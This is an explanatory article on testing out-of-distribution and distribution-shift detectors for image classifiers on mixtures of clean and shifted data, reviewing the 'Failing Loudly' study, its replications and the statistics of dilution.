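# Testing out-of-distribution detectors on mixtures of clean and shifted data

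## What is a mixed test set, and what is a silent failure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Engineers train it on labelled examples, and its accuracy depends on new inputs resembling those examples. When an input does not resemble them, the classifier must still pick a class from the list, and its output often looks no different from a reliable one. Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with identifying such inputs. Researchers test its methods on mixed test sets, where some inputs resemble the training data, others do not, and the experimenter decides how many of each to include.

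A car park might use a classifier to sort pictures from its entrance camera into cars, vans, lorries and motorcycles, and charge each vehicle by class. On cold mornings, the lens fogs for some of the pictures. The classifier still labels them, and sometimes it labels a van as a car. To test whether a detector would detect the fog, an engineer can take old photographs whose correct labels she knows, add artificial fog to some of them, shuffle them all together and run the detector on the mixture.

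### The mixture and the kinds of shift

The clear pictures in her pile are clean inputs: they come from the same distribution as the training data, which is to say that the same kinds of picture turn up with the same probabilities. Most papers call them in-distribution. The foggy pictures are shifted inputs, or out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, because they come from some other distribution. Write p for the clean distribution, r for the shifted one and δ for the share of shifted inputs. The pile as a whole then follows the mixture

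q = (1 − δ)p + δr

A picture drawn from q is foggy with probability δ and clear otherwise. At δ = 0 every picture is clear, and at δ = 1 every picture is foggy. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same mixture to describe a system in use, where the probability is unknown. The engineer knows δ in her test because she set it, but the car park's owner doesn't know what it will be once the system is in use.

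She also controls the shift strength and the number of inputs. Shift strength is how far each shifted input differs from its original (here, how dense the fog is). It changes r itself, while δ sets the share of inputs drawn from r, so light haze on every picture and thick fog on one picture in ten are quite different tests. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018; final version 2019) varied all three, with shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, three strengths, and between 10 and 10,000 inputs.

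Fog is a covariate shift, meaning that it changes the inputs but not the correct labels. In symbols, the distribution of the inputs x changes while p(y | x), the probability of label y given input x, stays fixed. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list causes similar to the fog in the car park: cameras that produce blurred images, more rain or fog than the designers expected, and a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. Very dense fog fits this formula less well, because the correct label is still "van" but the image may no longer hold enough detail to tell the van from a lorry.

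In label shift, by contrast, the mix of classes p(y) changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses medical diagnosis as its motivating example, because diseases cause symptoms. During an epidemic more patients have the disease, but label shift assumes that their symptoms are the usual ones. At the car park, a market day with twice as many vans would be an example of label shift.

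Other inputs come from classes that the classifier never learned, such as a tractor at the gate. This is new-class shift, which many papers call semantic shift. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give the example of a model that can tell cats from dogs and receives a picture of an airplane. The model cannot classify the picture correctly because airplane is not one of its classes.

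These types are coarse. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) treats each corruption or dataset as its own family, because the risks and remedies differ even within one type. Researchers also disagree about which shifts a detector should flag. Zhu and colleagues use "OOD detection" only for new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for detectors that judge inputs one at a time, has two versions of the test. In the standard version, the detector must separate new-class images from clean ones. The "full-spectrum" version adds corrupted and restyled images of the familiar classes, which the detector should accept and the classifier should label correctly, so flagging the foggy van would be a mistake.

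### Two tests built on the same mixture

Researchers put mixtures like this to two different uses, and the results are easy to confuse.

A per-input detector scores each input and flags it if the score crosses a threshold. To test one, the experimenter tags every input as clean or shifted, hides the tags from the detector, and afterwards compares the flags with the tags. A batch test gives one result for a whole batch of inputs. It compares the untagged batch with reference inputs known to be clean, to check whether both could plausibly have come from the same distribution. It usually outputs a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had shifted. The test raises an alarm if the p-value is below a preset level, commonly 0.05.

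Per-input detectors use three broad families of scores. A confidence score comes from the classifier's output. The usual one is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives its top class, and a low value counts as abnormal. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a baseline. A feature-distance score measures how far the input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, typically the layer just before the output. A likelihood score is the input's log-density under a generative model that has learned the distribution of the clean data.

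Here are ten photographs from the car park, four of them foggy, so δ = 0.4. The scores are invented. A higher score means a more abnormal photograph, and the detector flags anything above 0.5.

| Photograph | Hidden tag | Score | Detector | Classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.05 | accepts | right |
| B | clean | 0.10 | accepts | right |
| C | shifted | 0.15 | accepts | right |
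| D | clean | 0.20 | accepts | right |
| E | clean | 0.30 | accepts | wrong |
| F | shifted | 0.35 | accepts | wrong |
| G | clean | 0.40 | accepts | right |
| H | clean | 0.70 | flags | right |
| I | shifted | 0.80 | flags | wrong |
| J | shifted | 0.90 | flags | wrong |

The per-input detector returns a score and a decision for each of the ten photographs, so an attendant could pull out H, I and J and look at them. The batch test returns one p-value for all ten. If it is 0.21, the test raises no alarm, because 0.21 is above 0.05. If it were 0.01, the attendant would learn that something about the batch was off, but not which photographs to pull out. Rabanser and colleagues state that their method, a batch test, cannot decide whether any given sample is in- or out-of-distribution. They also note that with a batch of one, their method reduces to ordinary anomaly detection.

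An engineer can count per-input flags to get a rough verdict on a batch, but she can't work out from a batch verdict which inputs to flag. Some shifts, however, exist only at the level of the batch. On the market day with twice as many vans, each photograph is ordinary, so a per-input detector has nothing to find. *Failing Loudly* tests a shift of this kind by removing some of the inputs of a single class and leaving the remaining images unchanged.

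### Counting the mistakes

With a per-input detector, a false alarm is a clean input that the detector flags. In the table that is H, one of six clean photographs. A missed shift is a shifted input that the detector accepts, and there are two of those, C and F, out of four. Zhu and colleagues combine the two error rates into a single risk by weighting each with its share of the mixture. With δ for the shifted share, it comes to

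(1 − δ) × 1/6 + δ × 2/4 = 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

or three wrong decisions in ten.

All of those counts depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on the ranking. It is the chance that a random shifted input scores as more abnormal than a random clean one. Four foggy photographs and six clear ones make 24 pairs. Among the foggy photographs, C outscores two clear ones (A and B), F outscores four, and I and J each outscore all six. The foggy photograph therefore scores higher in 18 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

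FPR95 uses a threshold again, this time set so that the detector accepts 95% of the clean inputs. The score is the fraction of shifted inputs that the detector also accepts, so lower is better. Six clean photographs are too few for this, so suppose the engineer has 20 clean photographs and 10 foggy ones. She sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 19 of the 20 clean ones. If it also accepts four of the foggy ones, FPR95 is 0.4.

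FPR95 stands for "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", a name that makes sense only if "positive" means clean. But Zhang and colleagues count shifted inputs as positives, and Hendrycks and Gimpel report results under both conventions. Switching conventions doesn't change AUROC if the score's sign is also switched, but it can change an error rate at a fixed threshold. Comparing FPR95 figures from two papers therefore requires knowing which class each paper counts as positive.

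The terms have different meanings for a batch test because it judges a whole batch at once. A false alarm is an alarm on an entirely clean batch, and a well-behaved test at a level of 0.05 should raise about five in 100 such batches. A missed shift is a batch drawn from the mixture that raises no alarm. The detection rate is the fraction of shifted batches that raise an alarm, so 13 alarms on 20 foggy batches give a rate of 0.65. This rate is not comparable to an AUROC of 0.65, although both are numbers between 0 and 1 that describe a "shift detector".

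### When a missed shift is a silent failure

None of these measures uses the last column of the table, which records whether the classifier was right, even though that is the column that matters to the car park's owner.

Photograph C is foggy, and the detector didn't flag it. The classifier still labelled it correctly, so the driver paid the correct fee. The detector also missed photograph F, which the classifier labelled wrongly. Both are missed shifts, but only F is a silent failure, which is a wrong prediction that raises no alarm. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses the term this way for per-input confidence scores, where it means an incorrect prediction with a high score. In one of the paper's examples, a brighter exposure makes a malignant skin lesion look benign, and the failure goes undetected.

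Photograph E is also a silent failure, even though it has no fog. Classifiers make mistakes on clean inputs, and a detector that looks only for shift isn't designed to flag them. The classifier has no correct class for tractors, so every tractor the detector misses is a silent failure. The number of missed shifted inputs therefore equals the number of silent failures among them when the shift is a new class, but it can overstate that number under covariate shift, because the classifier may still label some of those inputs correctly.

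Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, note that deployed vision systems automatically accept a prediction when its confidence is high enough and abstain otherwise, so they accept confident errors without warning. The natural measure for such a system is selective risk, the average loss on the inputs it accepts. In the table, the detector accepts seven photographs, two of which have wrong labels, so the selective risk is 2/7, or about 0.29. Without a detector, the error rate would have been 4/10, or 0.4.

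The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating a case that involves both a degraded view and a missing or late warning. Tesla's Full Self-Driving is a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone, and Tesla added a monitor meant to recognise when the view has degraded. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect the impaired visibility or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. The agency counts nine incidents, one of them fatal. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the monitor might have affected three of the nine. In its July letter *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names glare, fog and airborne dust, and asks Tesla to explain how the monitor identifies an obscured view,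 whether by confidence scores, sensor checks or other means. Because the inquiry is still open, it would be premature to class the monitor with either kind of detector here.

For a batch test, a silent failure is a harmful shift in the batch that raises no alarm. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that causes an excessive loss of performance relative to normal conditions, so someone has to decide how much loss is excessive. Suppose the car park's classifier is right on 96% of clear pictures and 60% of foggy ones, and the owner will accept an accuracy of 93% or more. A batch of 1,000 with δ = 0.05 contains 50 foggy pictures, and the classifier gets 20 of them wrong. It also gets 38 of the 950 clear ones wrong, so its accuracy is 94.2%. The shift is within tolerance, and a batch test that raises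 no alarm has not failed silently. However, 20 drivers with foggy pictures have the wrong fee, and if a per-input detector accepted those pictures, each one is a silent failure of that detector. If δ rises to 0.3, accuracy falls to 85.2%, which is below the owner's limit, so a batch test that raises no alarm has also failed silently.

The choice of target also determines what counts as a false alarm. An alarm at δ = 0.05 is correct for a test that looks for any shift, but false for a monitor that looks for harmful shift, because the shift is not yet harmful. Rabanser and colleagues found a harmless shift in COIL-100, a set of photographs of objects from many angles. Their batch test correctly detected that the new angles differed from the old ones, but the classifier's accuracy did not fall.

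Harmful shifts are hard to tell from harmless ones because a classifier in use receives inputs without correct labels, so nobody can compute its error on them directly. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) propose a batch-level alarm for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), models that make predictions on a new table of data without retraining. They briefly retrain the last part of the network to contradict its own predictions on the new batch while staying accurate on a small labelled set of clean inputs. These two aims conflict on a clean batch but hardly interfere on a badly shifted one, where the error on the labelled set therefore drops lower than usual and triggers the alarm. Across 14 datasets, the method matched or beat 15 existing detectors on harmful shifts and was much less likely to go off on harmless ones. The supporting proof covers only extreme shifts,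 so the evidence for moderate ones is experimental.

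## What did the 2019 study "Failing Loudly" test and find?

When Rabanser and colleagues began work on "Failing Loudly", engineers had no established way to detect a shift in a batch of images. Statisticians had good tests for comparing two samples of a single quantity, such as two lists of heights. But a small image consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and tests that compare so many at once tend to lose power. The study therefore compared ways of shrinking each image to a few numbers before testing, and tried them all on the same set of artificial shifts.

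"Failing Loudly" compared only batch tests. It mentions per-input detectors, including MSP, as related work, but did not run any detector based on confidence or likelihood scores. Its results therefore do not show whether a batch test is better or worse than a per-input detector.

### Reducing each image to a few numbers

The procedure takes a reference sample of clean images from a distribution p and an unlabelled batch of new images from a distribution q. A fixed function turns each image into a short list of numbers, called its representation, and a statistical test compares the representations of the two samples.

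Rabanser and colleagues tried eight representations. The baseline was the raw pixels, with 784 values per image in one dataset and 3,072 in the other. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the training images vary most and records each image's position along the first 32. Sparse random projection multiplies the pixels by a random matrix of mostly zeros to get 32 weighted sums, and it requires no training. An autoencoder is a neural network designed to compress an image in a narrow layer, here to 32 numbers, and then reconstruct the image from them. The researchers used the narrow layer of a trained autoencoder as one representation and that of an untrained autoencoder with random weights as another.

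The remaining three representations come from classifiers. The first is the softmax outputs, the probabilities that an ordinary image classifier gives to each of its ten classes. The second is the predicted class alone. The third comes from a domain classifier, a separate network trained to tell reference images from new ones. It trains on half of each sample and then predicts which sample each remaining image came from. If clearly more than half of its predictions are right, the two samples must differ. Engineers have to train a new domain classifier for every batch but can reuse the other representations.

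All these reductions throw information away. Two different distributions of images can produce the same distribution of representations, and then no test on the representations can tell them apart. Rabanser and colleagues concede that such cases are easy to construct, but they expect them to arise rarely by accident. They do not offer their methods as a defence against an attacker.

### Black box shift detection

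Lipton and colleagues proposed testing a classifier's outputs to detect shift. They call this black box shift detection because it doesn't require access to the classifier's internal workings. They imagine a pneumonia predictor trained in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January, it predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The predictor hasn't changed, so the patients coming in must be different.

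Their theory covers label shift. Because the images within each class look the same as before, the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rates, and the distribution of its predicted labels ŷ is

q(ŷ) = Σ_y p(ŷ | y) q(y)

Suppose only cars and vans use the car park, and the classifier labels 10% of cars and 80% of vans as vans. If 30% of the vehicles are vans, it labels 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 31% of them as vans. On a market day with 60% vans, it labels 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 52% as vans. In general, this share is 0.1 + 0.7v, where v is the true share of vans, so any change in v changes it. The engineer can also work backwards from the 52% to find v. If the classifier instead labelled half of the cars and half of the vans as vans, the share would be 50% whatever the value of v, and she couldn't use it to detect a change.

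These two classifiers differ in whether their confusion matrix, the table of how often each true class receives each label, is invertible. Lipton and colleagues prove that if the matrix is invertible and the new data contain no unfamiliar classes, the mix of predicted labels changes if and only if the mix of true classes does, even if the classifier is inaccurate.

The proof doesn't cover covariate shifts such as fog, because they can change the error rates. These changes can also cancel out. Fog might cause as many vans to be mistaken for cars as cars for vans, leaving the label counts unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues still tested the method on covariate shifts to see how it would perform without the proof's guarantee.

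### The statistical tests

For a single number, such as the probability of "van", they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. Let F_p(z) be the fraction of reference images whose value is at most z, and F_q(z) the same fraction for the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = sup_z |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|

If 70% of the reference images have a "van" probability of 0.5 or less, but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap at 0.5 is 0.25, so Z is at least 0.25. The p-value also depends on the sample sizes, because a gap of 0.25 could easily arise by chance in a batch of ten images but almost never in a batch of 10,000.

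A representation of K numbers requires K such tests, and each additional test increases the chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by requiring the smallest of the K p-values to be below α/K for an alarm, where α is the significance level. With α = 0.05, the threshold is 0.005 for ten softmax outputs, about 0.0016 for 32 principal components and about 0.000016 for 3,072 raw pixel values. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate to at most 0.05 however the numbers depend on each other, but it makes real shifts harder to detect.

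Because KS tests look at each number separately, they cannot detect a change that affects only how the numbers vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole representations instead. It maps each one to a point in a very large feature space and measures the squared distance between the average reference point, μ_p, and the average new point, μ_q:

MMD² = ‖μ_p − μ_q‖²

Nobody has to compute the points themselves. A kernel function κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ) measures how similar two representations are, with values near 1 for close neighbours and near 0 for distant ones. Rabanser and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample. For m reference images x and n new images x′, the estimate is

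MMD² ≈ [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} κ(x_i, x_j) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} κ(x′_i, x′_j) − [2/(mn)] Σ_{i,j} κ(x_i, x′_j)

The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the last is twice the average similarity between the samples. If both samples come from the same distribution, the terms roughly cancel. To get a p-value, the researchers pooled the images, split them at random many times and counted how often a random split gave an MMD² at least as large as the original split did. The number of image pairs grows with the square of the sample size, so they ran MMD only on batches of up to 1,000 images.

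The other two representations need simpler tests. For the predicted class, a chi-squared test compares the number of images assigned to each class with the number expected if both samples had the same mix of predicted classes. For the domain classifier, a binomial test checks whether its accuracy on the held-out half differs from 50%.

### The simulated shifts

The main experiments used two standard collections of small images, each with ten classes: MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles. In each case the researchers set aside 10,000 clean images for reference and another 10,000 to which they applied the shifts. There were ten kinds of shift:

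- Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100, which gives three shifts.
- Rotation, sideways movement and zoom in combination, again at three strengths. The weakest used 10-degree rotations and the strongest 90-degree ones.
- Adversarial changes, which are small alterations computed to mislead a classifier.
- Removal of some images of one class.
- Two combinations: medium rotation, movement and zoom together with class removal, and the same image changes in a batch where every image belongs to a single class.

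"Failing Loudly" tested each shift with δ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0 and with eight batch sizes. It used a significance level of 0.05 and repeated every test on five random splits of the data.

In some of these experiments, δ measures something other than the share of shifted inputs. For class removal, it is the fraction of one class that the researchers removed. With ten classes of equal size, δ = 0.1 removes about 1% of the images and leaves the rest unchanged. In the combined shifts, a batch can be shifted more than δ indicates, because one part of each shift stays fixed. When δ sets the amount of class removal, half of the images are rotated, moved and zoomed whatever the value of δ. In the single-class batches, nine classes are missing even before any image is altered.

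### Which method detected the most shifts

The table shows the detection rate for each test and number of new images, averaged over all ten shifts and all three values of δ.

| Representation | KS, 200 | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 200 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Random projection | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
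| Untrained autoencoder | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Trained autoencoder | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Softmax outputs | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

"Failing Loudly" found that KS tests on a classifier's softmax outputs detected shift best. Anyone who already runs a classifier can use this method without further training. With 1,000 images, it did much better than every alternative, but with 10,000, an untrained network with random weights came within 0.02 of it.

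The advantage of the softmax outputs also depends on the test they are paired with. With MMD, they detected 35% of shifts at 200 images, fewer than either autoencoder. Keeping only the predicted class did worse still, detecting 22% at 200 images and 57% at 10,000. One likely reason is that a shift can make the classifier less sure of many images without changing the classes it predicts. The domain classifier has to learn from half of the batch, so it is nearly useless on small batches. It detected 1% of shifts with ten images, 21% with 100 and 67% with 10,000.

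Even the best method missed about half of the shifted batches of 200 images. The chance level for a batch test is its false-alarm rate, here 0.05, not the 0.5 that Rabanser and colleagues use. The softmax method's detection rate of 0.28 with only 20 images is therefore better than chance.

### How the kind, strength and share of the shift mattered

The averages hide large differences between the shifts. These are the detection rates for softmax outputs with KS tests:

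| Shift | 200 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium noise | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Strong noise | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Weak rotation, movement and zoom | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Strong rotation, movement and zoom | 0.77 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial changes | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
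| Class removal | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Medium image changes and class removal | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Single class and medium image changes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each entry averages over the three values of δ. The entries are multiples of 1/30, which fits two datasets, three values of δ and five splits, so each rate seems to come from 30 runs. The 0.10 for weak noise would then be three alarms in 30 runs. If the runs were independent, 30 entirely clean batches would produce three or more false alarms about one time in five, so there is no good evidence that the test detected weak noise. The paper's text lists medium noise as both an easy shift and a hard one. The table shows that it was hard to detect, since the test missed it in nearly two-thirds of runs even with 10,000 images.

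Class removal has a surprisingly low detection rate, given that it is a label shift and Lipton and colleagues designed the method for label shift. Under their theorem, a change in the mix of classes must change the predicted labels, but that change may be too small to detect. Removing a tenth of one class lowers its share of the batch from 10% to about 9%.

Rabanser and colleagues also sorted the shifts by strength. With 10,000 images, they report rates of 0.54 for small shifts, 0.76 for medium and 1.00 for large. But the groups also differ in the kinds of shift they include, since class removal counts as small, adversarial changes as medium and both combinations as large. The rows for noise are a cleaner comparison because only the strength varies, and the rate rises from 0.10 to 0.37 to 1.00.

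The detection rate also rose with the share of shifted inputs, δ. With 200 images, it was 0.28 at δ = 0.1, 0.60 at δ = 0.5 and 0.70 at δ = 1.0. With 10,000 images, it was 0.66, 0.85 and 0.86. The two combinations raise the averages at δ = 0.1, because they are heavily shifted whatever the value of δ. The test detected both of them in every run at 1,000 and at 10,000 images. Without them, the average at δ = 0.1 drops from 0.66 to a little under 0.6 with 10,000 images, and from 0.54 to a little over 0.4 with 1,000.

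When only a tenth of the images have changed, the unchanged images dilute the difference that a batch test measures. Rabanser and colleagues reasonably suggest that outlier detection, which checks each input separately, might work better in this case, but they did not test it.

### Judging whether a shift is harmful

A detected shift may not matter, so "Failing Loudly" also proposes a way to estimate the harm. A person supplies the correct labels for the new images that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier's accuracy on those images is below a level the user has chosen, the shift is considered harmful.

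The method therefore needs some correct labels, which a classifier in use normally lacks. Rabanser and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but they found that the number of labels can be 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the number of images, so 10 to 100 labels might be enough for a batch of 10,000. Some need for labels is hard to avoid because, as Nguyen and colleagues show in their work on tabular models, the loss of accuracy depends on how much of the data moves into the region where the model makes mistakes, and no statistic computed without labels can measure that. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by making assumptions about the kind of shift.

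The method also tends to overstate a shift's harm to the whole batch, because it measures harm to the most unusual inputs. In the car park with δ = 0.05, a good domain classifier would pick out mostly foggy pictures, and the original classifier is right on only 60% of those. The engineer would conclude that the shift was harmful, even though accuracy on the whole batch is 94.2% and the owner would accept 93%. The harm to unusual inputs is still useful to know. A NeurIPS reviewer of "Failing Loudly" remarked that this part of the paper was not very developed.

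The COIL-100 result shows why it matters to distinguish harmless shifts from harmful ones. "Failing Loudly" used views from 0 to 175 degrees as the reference and views from 180 to 355 degrees as the new batch. Its tests raised an alarm on this split, but the shift was harmless, so an owner who stopped using the classifier in response would have gained nothing. As a control, the study also shuffled the angles at random, and the tests then correctly raised no alarm.

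Rabanser and colleagues rated some of their ten simulated shifts as harmless. The softmax test missed each kind of shift, including the harmless ones, in at least some of the runs on small batches, so some of the misses that lower its detection rate would not have been silent failures.

### The shift inside MNIST

MNIST is officially split into training and test images, which researchers usually assume follow the same distribution. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on this split as a check, and the tests indicated a shift between the two sets.

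Many of the images that the domain classifier found most unusual were sixes. On average, the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, while those in the test set are more open and better centred. The researchers compared the two groups of sixes pixel by pixel with KS tests and got a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ for 784 pixels. Their harm check rated the shift as harmless, and they say it is barely visible to the eye.

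*Failing Loudly* doesn't explain where the difference came from, but the history of the dataset suggests an answer. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the MNIST digits to their writers and found that 4,999 of the 10,000 test images came from just 48 employees of the US Census Bureau, and nearly all of the rest from high school students. According to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), the creators of MNIST made sure that no writer appeared in both the training set and the test set. Different people write sixes differently, and 48 people are few enough for their habits to show up in an average. None of these papers tested that explanation.

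MNIST's creators put different writers in the training and test sets because a classifier should work on handwriting from people it wasn't trained on. A sufficiently sensitive batch test will report this change of writers as a shift, even though it was deliberate.

### Replications and extensions

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* to check their own software. They reran KS tests on raw pixels, KS tests on random projections, and MMD. Averaged over batch sizes, their detection rates differed from the published ones by 0.03 to 0.05, depending on the method. The largest discrepancies, of about 0.14, were for random projections, and one of these remains largely unexplained. They ran each shift 15 times on each dataset, which supports the reading that the original rates are based on 30 runs. They did not rerun the softmax method, which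 had performed best in the original study, so their work confirms only the baseline results.

Their results also separate the values of δ for each kind of shift, which the original tables don't do. For Gaussian noise, the median p-value of the raw-pixel KS test fell below 0.05 with 50 images at δ = 1.0, 200 at δ = 0.5 and 10,000 at δ = 0.1. For rotation, movement and zoom at δ = 0.1, the median never fell below 0.05 for any of the three methods at any batch size. The combined shifts needed only 50 to 100 images at δ = 0.1, as one would expect if most of the shift in those batches does not depend on δ.

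On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, both KS methods detected none of the adversarial changes and MMD detected 7%. In the original study, the softmax method detected 83% of adversarial changes, although that figure averages over both datasets. Pullu and colleagues explain that a test on pixels misses these changes because they push images across the classifier's decision boundary while hardly altering the distribution of any pixel. It makes sense that a test on the classifier's outputs should do better, since the attacker set out to change those outputs.

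The opposite problem appears when a shift affects something that the classifier doesn't use. *Failing Conceptually* (Wijaya, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) followed the same protocol with 100 runs, using drawings of simple shapes that varied in size and position. Its classifier had to name only the shape. Tests on the classifier's outputs worked well when the researchers removed some of the shapes, but they detected changes in size or position only in some cases, and only in large batches. The paper attributes this to training, which doesn't reward a classifier for keeping information that its task doesn't require. PCA and random projection keep such information and did better on changes of position.

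Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, found the same pattern in hospital images. The softmax test was best at detecting label shift, in this case a change in how common a disease was. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. When the mix of scanners changed in a set of mammograms, it detected 25% of the shifts with 250 examinations. MMD tests on image features detected at least 80% of these scanner shifts, except when the features came from a network with random weights. Roschewitz and colleagues then combined the softmax test with an MMD test on features from a network trained without labels. With 1,000 images, the combination detected more than 80% of shifts of nearly every kind.

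The ranking can change from one medical task to another. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared three shift detectors for a system that grades eye disease. According to Roschewitz and colleagues, the softmax test and the domain classifier both detected the shifts when given enough images, and MMD was less accurate. An engineer who doesn't know which shift to expect has good reason to run more than one test.

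MNIST and CIFAR-10 are small and simple, so it was unclear whether the softmax method would work with more classes and larger images. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, tried it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They report AUROC for whole batches instead of single inputs. With a standard ResNet50 network, the softmax method scored 0.61 on batches of 10 images, 0.87 on batches of 50 and 1.00 on batches of 1,000. It was the second-best method overall. Their own method, which checks how many images exceed a series of confidence thresholds, did better on small batches and scored 0.95 with 50 images. It is also much faster, because it doesn't go through the whole reference set for each new batch.

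Bar-Shalom and colleagues also tested a method that Rabanser and colleagues had left out. They computed per-input confidence scores, including MSP, for every image in a batch and compared each score's average with its average for clean images. On ResNet50 with 1,000 images, these averaged scores reached an AUROC of only 0.88 to 0.90, when the softmax method was already perfect. Averaging reduces each image to one number and compares only the means, whereas the softmax method compares the full distribution of every class probability. These confidence scores therefore make a weaker batch test, but they were designed to pick out individual shifted images, and this experiment did not measure how well they do that.

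Rabanser and colleagues tested separate batches of data and left continuous streams for future work. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) adapts the KS test to a stream by comparing a sliding window of the classifier's most recent scores with a fixed reference sample. Pullu and colleagues inserted artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop and ran their tests on it. The KS test, which had closely matched the 2019 figures on benchmark data, raised an alarm at every point in the table, whether or not the data had been changed. Two columns of identification numbers differed between the reference rows and the new rows, and this masked any other difference.

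## Why does a small share of shifted inputs escape a test on the whole batch?

When a tenth of the images were shifted (δ = 0.1), the softmax test in *Failing Loudly* missed about a third of the shifted batches, even with 10,000 images per batch. Simple arithmetic explains why small shares are hard for tests of this kind to detect.

### How clean inputs dilute a shift

Take a single score, such as the probability of "van", and let F_p(z), F_r(z) and F_q(z) be the fractions of clean, shifted and mixed inputs that score at most z. Because q = (1 − δ)p + δr,

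F_q(z) − F_p(z) = (1 − δ)F_p(z) + δF_r(z) − F_p(z) = δ[F_r(z) − F_p(z)]

The KS distance is the largest such gap, so if it is D between clean and shifted inputs, it is δD between clean inputs and the mixture. For example, if the distance between clear and foggy pictures is 0.4, the distance between clear pictures and a batch with one foggy picture in ten is only 0.04.

MMD shrinks even faster. The average point of the mixture is μ_q = (1 − δ)μ_p + δμ_r, so

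‖μ_q − μ_p‖² = δ²‖μ_r − μ_p‖²

and at δ = 0.1 the squared distance is a hundredth of its undiluted value.

Chance variation doesn't shrink as the share δ of shifted inputs falls. Even a clean batch of n inputs differs a little from the reference sample, and with ample reference data the KS distance between them is typically around 1/√n. A shift is detectable only if δD is clearly larger than that, so the batch size needed grows roughly as 1/δ², and halving the share of shifted inputs roughly quadruples it. The same scaling holds for MMD, because chance variation in its squared estimate falls as 1/n while the signal falls as δ².

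Huang (2020) proves a version of this in *Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures in a Two-Sample Problem*, for two samples of comparable size where the shifted scores all move up by the same amount. As the samples grow, the KS test's error rates go to zero if √n × δ × D grows without limit, and the test has no power if that product goes to zero.

### A worked example

Suppose an engineer runs KS tests on ten softmax outputs, each at the Bonferroni-corrected level of 0.005. She has 10,000 reference inputs, and for the output that changes most, D is 0.4. For a batch of n inputs, the critical value is approximately

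√(½ ln(2/0.005)) × √(1/n + 1/10,000) ≈ 1.73 × √(1/n + 1/10,000)

Setting this equal to δD and solving for n gives the batch size at which the distance reaches the critical value.

| δ | Distance δD | Batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 19 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 75 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 2,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 30,000 |
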